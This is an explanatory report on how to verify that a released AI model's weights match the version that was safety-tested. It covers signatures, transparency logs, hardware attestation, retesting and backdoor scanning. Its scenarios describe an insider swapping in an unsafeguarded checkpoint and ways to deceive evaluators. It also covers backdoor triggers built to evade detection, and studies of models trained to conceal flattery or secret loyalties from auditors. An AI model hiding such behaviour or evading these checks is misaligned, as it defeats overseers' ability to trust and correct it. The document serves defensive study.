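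OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had been tuned for chat and other products, and could also handle images. But the change of model may not explain the whole drop, because the preview used more computing power than OpenAI made available for the released version. ARC Prize also reports that the preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

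Sometimes a developer decides that a change to a model is too small to invalidate earlier tests. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 lists a "near-final checkpoint" and a later release among the versions tested. According to a copy of the card's *Scope of testing* section, the later training improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. OpenAI judged that its earlier tests for severe risks still applied.

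That may have been a reasonable decision, but comparing digests could not have supported it, because the digests would differ whether OpenAI had changed one weight or replaced the whole model. Matching digests show that two models are the same, but if the digests differ, someone has to find out what changed and perhaps repeat some of the tests.

### Which checkpoint did the developer test?

The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 give some information about which weights were evaluated. Anthropic writes that its results come from the "final snapshots" of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 unless it specifies otherwise, and that each section identifies which of the two it tested. This is useful because readers can at least tell when a result comes from an earlier version.

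Developers have good reasons to test other versions too. Anthropic used the helpful-only version to test whether the model could run a campaign to influence public opinion, since safeguards might have hidden its capabilities. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators different versions, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not. A safety assessment may therefore depend on results from several checkpoints, only one of which becomes the product.

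OpenAI's cards show that a model's published results may not apply to the version people are using. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it was "continually iterating" on its models. When it compares a new model with an older one, it uses recent snapshots of the older one, whose scores may differ from those first published. The GPT-6 Astra card similarly notes that the scores published at launch apply to the versions evaluated at that time.

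A score also depends on how the developer ran the test, and a digest of the weights can't reveal mistakes in the test setup. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

An outside test of one release also provides little evidence about the next. Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development, but the UK institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

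"Final snapshot" and "final checkpoint" are the developer's labels for a stage in the process, and they don't identify exact files the way a digest does. If someone inside the company replaced the weights after the tests, the people writing the system card could keep using the label without knowing it no longer applied.

### No known employee attack and no known rate

No employee is known to have carried out any of the software attacks. Investigators linked most of them to outside groups, with varying confidence. The attacks are still relevant to the danger from employees because the intruders used access that some employees already had. They show that a company's systems will sign altered files, but not how often someone with legitimate access would try to make this happen.

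The nearest example from AI is one Gan and Ghodsi mention, in which a ByteDance intern sabotaged the company's internal models. It shows that an employee may be willing to tamper with models, but it did not involve signed weights released to the public.

The attacks also can't provide a realistic value for p. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many releases attackers altered and how many releases there were in total, and nobody has either number. The known cases are only the ones people discovered. The attackers also picked their targets carefully, so a company chosen at random might face a much lower risk than SolarWinds did, while a leading AI developer might face a higher one.

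None of these attacks involved model weights. That is only slightly reassuring, because NVIDIA and IBM didn't start signing their models until 2025, so there have been few signed releases to attack.

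## Ways to tie a weights release to its evaluation

Users currently have to take the developer's word that a signed model is the one that was safety-tested. They could instead check a signature from the evaluators, a public log, or a report from the hardware that runs the model, or they could rely on a signing process that no single party controls. Someone could also retest the released model, which easily exposes some kinds of tampering but is unlikely to catch others.

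### A signature from the evaluators

The evaluators compute a digest of every file in the model's folder while they have the model on their machines. They add a description of the tests, the safeguards in place and the results, and sign the whole statement with a key that nobody at the developer holds. When the model comes out, the user's machine computes its own list of digests and compares it with the signed lists from the evaluators and the developer. The model passes only if both signatures are valid and all three lists match.

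This needs no new cryptography. CoSAI already calls such statements property claims, and lets parties other than the developer add them as separate signed documents. CoSAI also suggests computing one digest over the whole list, so that an evaluation report could identify the exact model in a single line.

This check would have stopped software attacks that introduced a file nobody had tested. The ASUS attackers could not have produced a tester's statement for their altered updater, and neither could whoever signed X_TRADER after its retirement. TanStack's malicious packages came from runs whose tests had failed.

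Having testers sign the digest of the file they tested would not have stopped the attacks on CCleaner, SolarWinds or 3CX, because the malware was already in the program when the build finished. Testers would have tried the infected version, probably noticed nothing, and signed its digest. The equivalent for a model is tampering during training, before the tests.

Users still have to trust the evaluators to be honest and to hash the same files they test. Evaluators who test a model through an API, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, have no files to hash. If OpenAI had given METR a digest, METR could not have checked it, and signing it would have made OpenAI's claim look better supported than it was.

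No major developer appears to publish its weights with an evaluator's signature over their digests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors typically work for a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them. From the second level up, auditors also verify that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and estimate, with great uncertainty, that it might cost $1 million or more per audit, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the first.

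Most of that money would pay for months of access and analysis. Hashing a model takes minutes, so a company that already gives evaluators its files could add the digest comparison without waiting for the rest.

### Shared signing authority

A developer can also prevent anyone from signing a release alone. The simplest way is to require two separate signatures and have the user's software reject a model that lacks either. Another is to use a threshold signature scheme, which splits one key among, say, three holders so that any two can sign together but none can sign alone. The user's software checks one ordinary signature and needs no changes, but the user can't tell which holders took part.

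Splitting the signing key among several holders would have made the ASUS attackers' work much harder if they copied a key, because a single share would have been useless to them. It would also have helped the developer whose signing server BO Team took over, as long as the other shares were somewhere else. It would not have helped at Piriform or SolarWinds unless the holders had something to compare the files with, because they would have been expecting the release. For a model, the holders can compare the files with the evaluators' list.

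If two of the three shares are held by the developer's employees, those two can sign without the outsider, and so can an intruder who has both their passwords. Requiring an outside body to take part in every signature prevents this, but it can delay an urgent repair if that body is closed for the weekend. A developer could keep an emergency route that needs only its own signature, provided the user's software labels those releases as unevaluated.

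*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data through the weights to each of the model's answers. It is a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was due to expire on October 2, 2026. All the signing keys depend on one root key, which belongs to the provider. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who compromises it can forge the entire chain, and recommends secure hardware and key ceremonies involving several people.

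Those ceremonies protect the root key, but lower-level keys sign the weights, and the draft does not require several people to approve each of those signatures. It also has no evaluation step, so an untested model could have a complete and valid chain.

Spoczynski and Melara argue that one signature is not enough when data providers, the original developer, companies that fine-tune the model and those that run it all have something to vouch for. But their own system does not combine signatures from these parties. NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions for checking a model each mention only that company's own signature.

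### An insider swaps the checkpoint

Suppose an outside institute spends two weeks testing a model made up of three files. The institute signs a list of the files' digests, and the developer agrees that a release is valid only if both have signed it. The night before the release, an insider at the developer replaces the weights file with an earlier checkpoint that has no safeguards. The new file has the same name and size.

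The digests, shortened here to four characters, are now:

| File | Institute's signed list | Release folder |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 3f9a | c71e |
| tokenizer.json | 88d2 | 88d2 |
| config.json | 05bb | 05bb |

The developer's signing system accepts the folder and signs a list that contains c71e. Under ordinary model signing, every user's check would then succeed.

Here the institute also has to sign the release. Its software compares the release with its own list, finds a mismatch in the first row and does not sign. If the insider publishes the model anyway, the user's software reports a missing signature. The insider could attach the institute's genuine statement about the tested model, which has a valid signature, but the hash in that statement, 3f9a, would not match the c71e that the user's machine computes.

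To hide the swap, the insider needs an accomplice who can use the institute's key to sign a second statement, attributing the test results to weights the institute never tested. If the institute publishes all its statements, its other staff might notice one they can't match to any tests.

The insider can also deceive an honest institute. If the developer runs the test server and supplies the digest, the insider can report c71e while the server answers queries using the weights whose digest is 3f9a. If the insider swaps the weights before the tests begin, the institute will test the substitute and the digests will match.

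The earlier example assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering inside the developer, with 0.4 of that coming before the evaluation and 0.6 after it. Suppose that one in a hundred of the later cases involves an accomplice at the institute, and that the comparison catches all the others. The remaining chance is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.406 in 1,000.

Nearly all of this is tampering before the tests. A third signer would reduce the total from 0.406 to 0.4 at best, so the developer would do better to protect the training systems or improve the tests.

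### A public log that outsiders watch

A developer can watch a transparency log for unexpected signatures in its own name. Outsiders often can't tell which signatures are unexpected, because they don't know what the developer planned to release.

Evaluators could solve this problem by putting their signed statements in the same log. A university or a newspaper could then run a program that checks each new model signed in a developer's name and raises an alarm if no evaluation has the same digest. The program would not need the weights or any confidential information.

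If Windows had accepted only signatures recorded in a public log, each of the 230 altered ASUS updaters that Kaspersky collected would have had an entry there. The signature on X_TRADER would have appeared in the log about 19 months after the program was retired.

The infected versions of CCleaner, Orion and 3CX's application would have produced entries that matched planned releases. TanStack's entries would also have been hard to spot, unless the watcher knew that the release runs had failed.

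The log's operator could also be dishonest and show users a version of the log that includes a malicious release while showing watchers a version without it. Watchers can guard against this by comparing their copies with each other and with what users receive. Even with an honest operator, the log can reveal a malicious release only after it has been signed, and some people may have downloaded the model by then.

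Sigstore's public log is already running, but the ordinary certificates that IBM adopted with Granite 5.0 do not require a log entry. Someone with a copy of IBM's signing key might therefore be able to sign one of the newer models without leaving a public record.

### Hardware that reports the loaded weights

None of these measures helps someone who uses a model on a company's servers and never receives its files. For hosted models, the server's hardware can report what it has loaded.

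Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or alter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain how the processor proves to an outsider what is running there. The outsider sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The processor replies with

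r = Sign(hardware key, H(program), nonce).

The hardware key never leaves the processor, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The nonce shows the report is new, so the company can't record a report from an honest server and replay it from another.

This identifies the program but not necessarily the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the protected program hashes the weights it receives and includes the hash in the signed report.

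An evaluation under this system has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the protected area, the program inside quantizes it and signs a record linking the original weights' digest to the new one.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted tests. The program runs the tests and publishes a signed record of the digests and the result in a transparency log.
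3. When the developer later offers the model to users, another protected program hashes the weights it receives. If the digest differs from the one in the published record, the program stops.

The user can also receive a signed record with each answer that ties the answer to the model and its test result. The method hides the tests from the developer and the weights from the auditor, so it could suit companies that won't share their weights. METR could also have used it to get a trustworthy digest without having the weights.

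The system would catch an insider who swapped the weights on the server after the evaluation, or an employee who loaded the wrong version by accident. It would also catch a trick like SUNSPOT's. If a server checks a file on disk and then loads it, an intruder can replace the file in between and later put the original back. The protected program would detect this swap because it hashes the copy it has already received. Spoczynski and Melara warn of a similar gap when an ordinary processor checks the weights and then copies them to a GPU.

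Such a report would not have stopped any of the software attacks on the customers' computers, because it would have accurately given the digest of the malicious program. It would have been more useful at SolarWinds. If the compiler had run in a protected area and the report had included the digests of the source files the compiler read, those digests would have revealed the file that SUNSPOT substituted.

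Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model quantized to 4 bits. Producing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 with the protection, $2.61 on a comparable processor without it, and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected version produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The researchers expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times, but when they wrote, NVIDIA's protection did not cover models spread over several GPUs.

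Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack this kind of hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on several makers' processors, so that users can decide whose report to believe. This makes results harder to fake but a leak more likely, because one compromised processor is enough to expose the weights.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for a public agency that uses a model to help assess grant applications. The hardware report covers the weights, the instructions given to the model and the software that runs it. An independent verifier compares the report with a list of approved digests. The agency signs this list and puts it in a transparency log when it adopts its policy, so it can't quietly change the list later. A report of this kind could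 also be used to distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights.

Duddu and He note that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer this hardware through their cloud services. Using it to check the largest models is at a much earlier stage. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, had tested its system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on protected NVIDIA GPUs, but only with small models that were not in production. They place hardware reports at their fourth and highest level of assurance, a level they consider infeasible today and possible by late 2027 at the earliest.

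*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is a little more optimistic. It estimated that within one to four years it would be possible to prove that a deployed model is the same as the evaluated one, though it was uncertain whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

Sharif's draft would put the digest of the weights in a signed header with every answer. Without a hardware report to support it, that digest is only the provider's claim about its own server. The draft includes such a report when the provider sets up the model, but a user who checks only the signature on an answer would not see it. Comparing the digest with a list of known good versions is optional.

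### Testing the released model again

An outsider can also test the released model and compare the results with the published ones. The outsider doesn't need the developer's cooperation or have to trust its keys, and can often run the tests through an API. Such tests are good at finding differences that affect many answers. LMArena exposed the gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick by ranking the one Meta had released.

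It works much less well for behavior that appears only under rare conditions. The CCleaner attackers sent their second stage to about 40 of 2.27 million installations. If a security company had watched 1,000 of those machines, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them received the second stage was

1 − (1 − 40/2,270,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.017,

or a little under 2%. For a 95% chance, the company would have had to watch about 170,000 machines.

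The same formula applies to a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If a share q of the test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With CCleaner's proportion, 1,000 prompts would again have a less than 2% chance of including the trigger. But testing a model with 170,000 prompts is practical, because a computer can send them automatically.

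The attacker chooses the trigger and can make q far smaller than it was for CCleaner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens for a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. There are about 5.8 billion billion possible four-token sequences, so a tester who tried a billion of them at random would have about a 1 in 6 billion chance of hitting that exact one.

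In practice, a tester's odds of finding a trigger can be much better. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger, or a slightly wrong version of it, often activates the backdoor too. In some models, a single token was enough. A tester could find such a trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, which would take only 49,152 prompts for Khilar's small model. But an attacker can train a model to ignore partial or inexact triggers.

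The first stage of the CCleaner attack ran on a large number of machines, where security software eventually noticed it. Attackers who plant a trigger in a model may avoid this kind of detection, because the model doesn't need a first stage and may give no sign that anything is wrong until someone enters the trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

If an insider adds a backdoor after the evaluation, the digest of the weights changes, however well the backdoor is hidden. Searching for triggers is therefore most useful for finding backdoors that were present during the evaluation, and for checking models that have no digest from an evaluator.

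Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether any of them draws an unusual amount of the model's attention or makes its output unusually predictable.

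*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors trained to produce one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varied more. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

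Those are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, or even 10%. Suppose the rate is 1% and one released model in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner would flag about 11 clean models for every backdoored one it caught, and somebody would have to investigate every flagged model. Microsoft itself warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the normal behavior but never sees the trigger for a hidden behavior, so the two models differ most on prompts close to that trigger. One test model produced a Voldemort quote when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter, and the difference also rose sharply on related prompts.

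The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight models with backdoors, while a random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score was for a model whose trigger was a fixed tag, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble a tag. Haselhorst and colleagues added some groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. An auditor whose collection lacks such groups might do worse.

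Khilar found triggers without running the suspect model, by comparing its weights with those of the trusted model it came from. The method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then acted as the attacker and trained eight models to keep the score the method uses low. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoors still worked.

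*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested more generally whether auditors can find hidden behavior. It used 56 models trained to have behaviors such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to them. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts, even with ten guesses per attempt. With the best additional tool, it reached 58.0%. Some of these behaviors appear in ordinary conversations, so they should be easier to find than one with a rare trigger.

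Later methods did better on the same models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small add-ons that train a model to report what it has learned. With them, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behavior at least some of the time. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), retraining a limited part of each model exposed the behavior in all seven tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only the seven that showed the behavior clearly when given the right prompts.

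The results were much worse for models that secretly favored one particular person under narrow conditions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested five ways of questioning such models without access to their weights. The detection rate was 0% unless the auditor knew whom the model favored, and even then no method exceeded 17% on any model.

Some backdoors may also be impossible to find with any practical search. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights. The proofs don't cover backdoors that an attacker plants by training on poisoned examples, which may be easier to recover. An insider who can edit the weights file could construct the weights directly, but nobody has shown that the proofs extend to today's largest language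 models.
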